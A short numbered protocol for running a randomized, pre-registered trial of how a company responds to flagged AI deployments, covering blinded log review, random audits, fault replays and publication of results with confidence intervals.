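1. Before starting, write down the main outcome, the length of the trial and the result that would lead the company to change or drop the rule. Give a copy to someone outside the team.
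2. Respond to severe flags immediately. Assign milder ones at random to one of two responses.
3. Start counting incidents after the assignment, so that the bad month that raised the flag does not enter the comparison.
4. Keep every assigned deployment in the results, including those whose review never took place and those that the company later shut down.
5. Have people who don't know which response a deployment received read a random sample of its logs. Record completed tasks, refusals and hours of staff time too.
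6. Replay each repaired fault with both the old version and the new one, and add some similar tasks that the engineers have not seen.
7. Audit 75 unflagged deployments each quarter, chosen at random.
8. Publish the results inside the company with their confidence intervals, separately for each model version, and repeat the trial after a major change of model.

A company with only 20 deployments will not have enough incidents for the trial. It can still do the replays and audit every deployment once a year, and it could run the trial jointly with other companies that use the same model.
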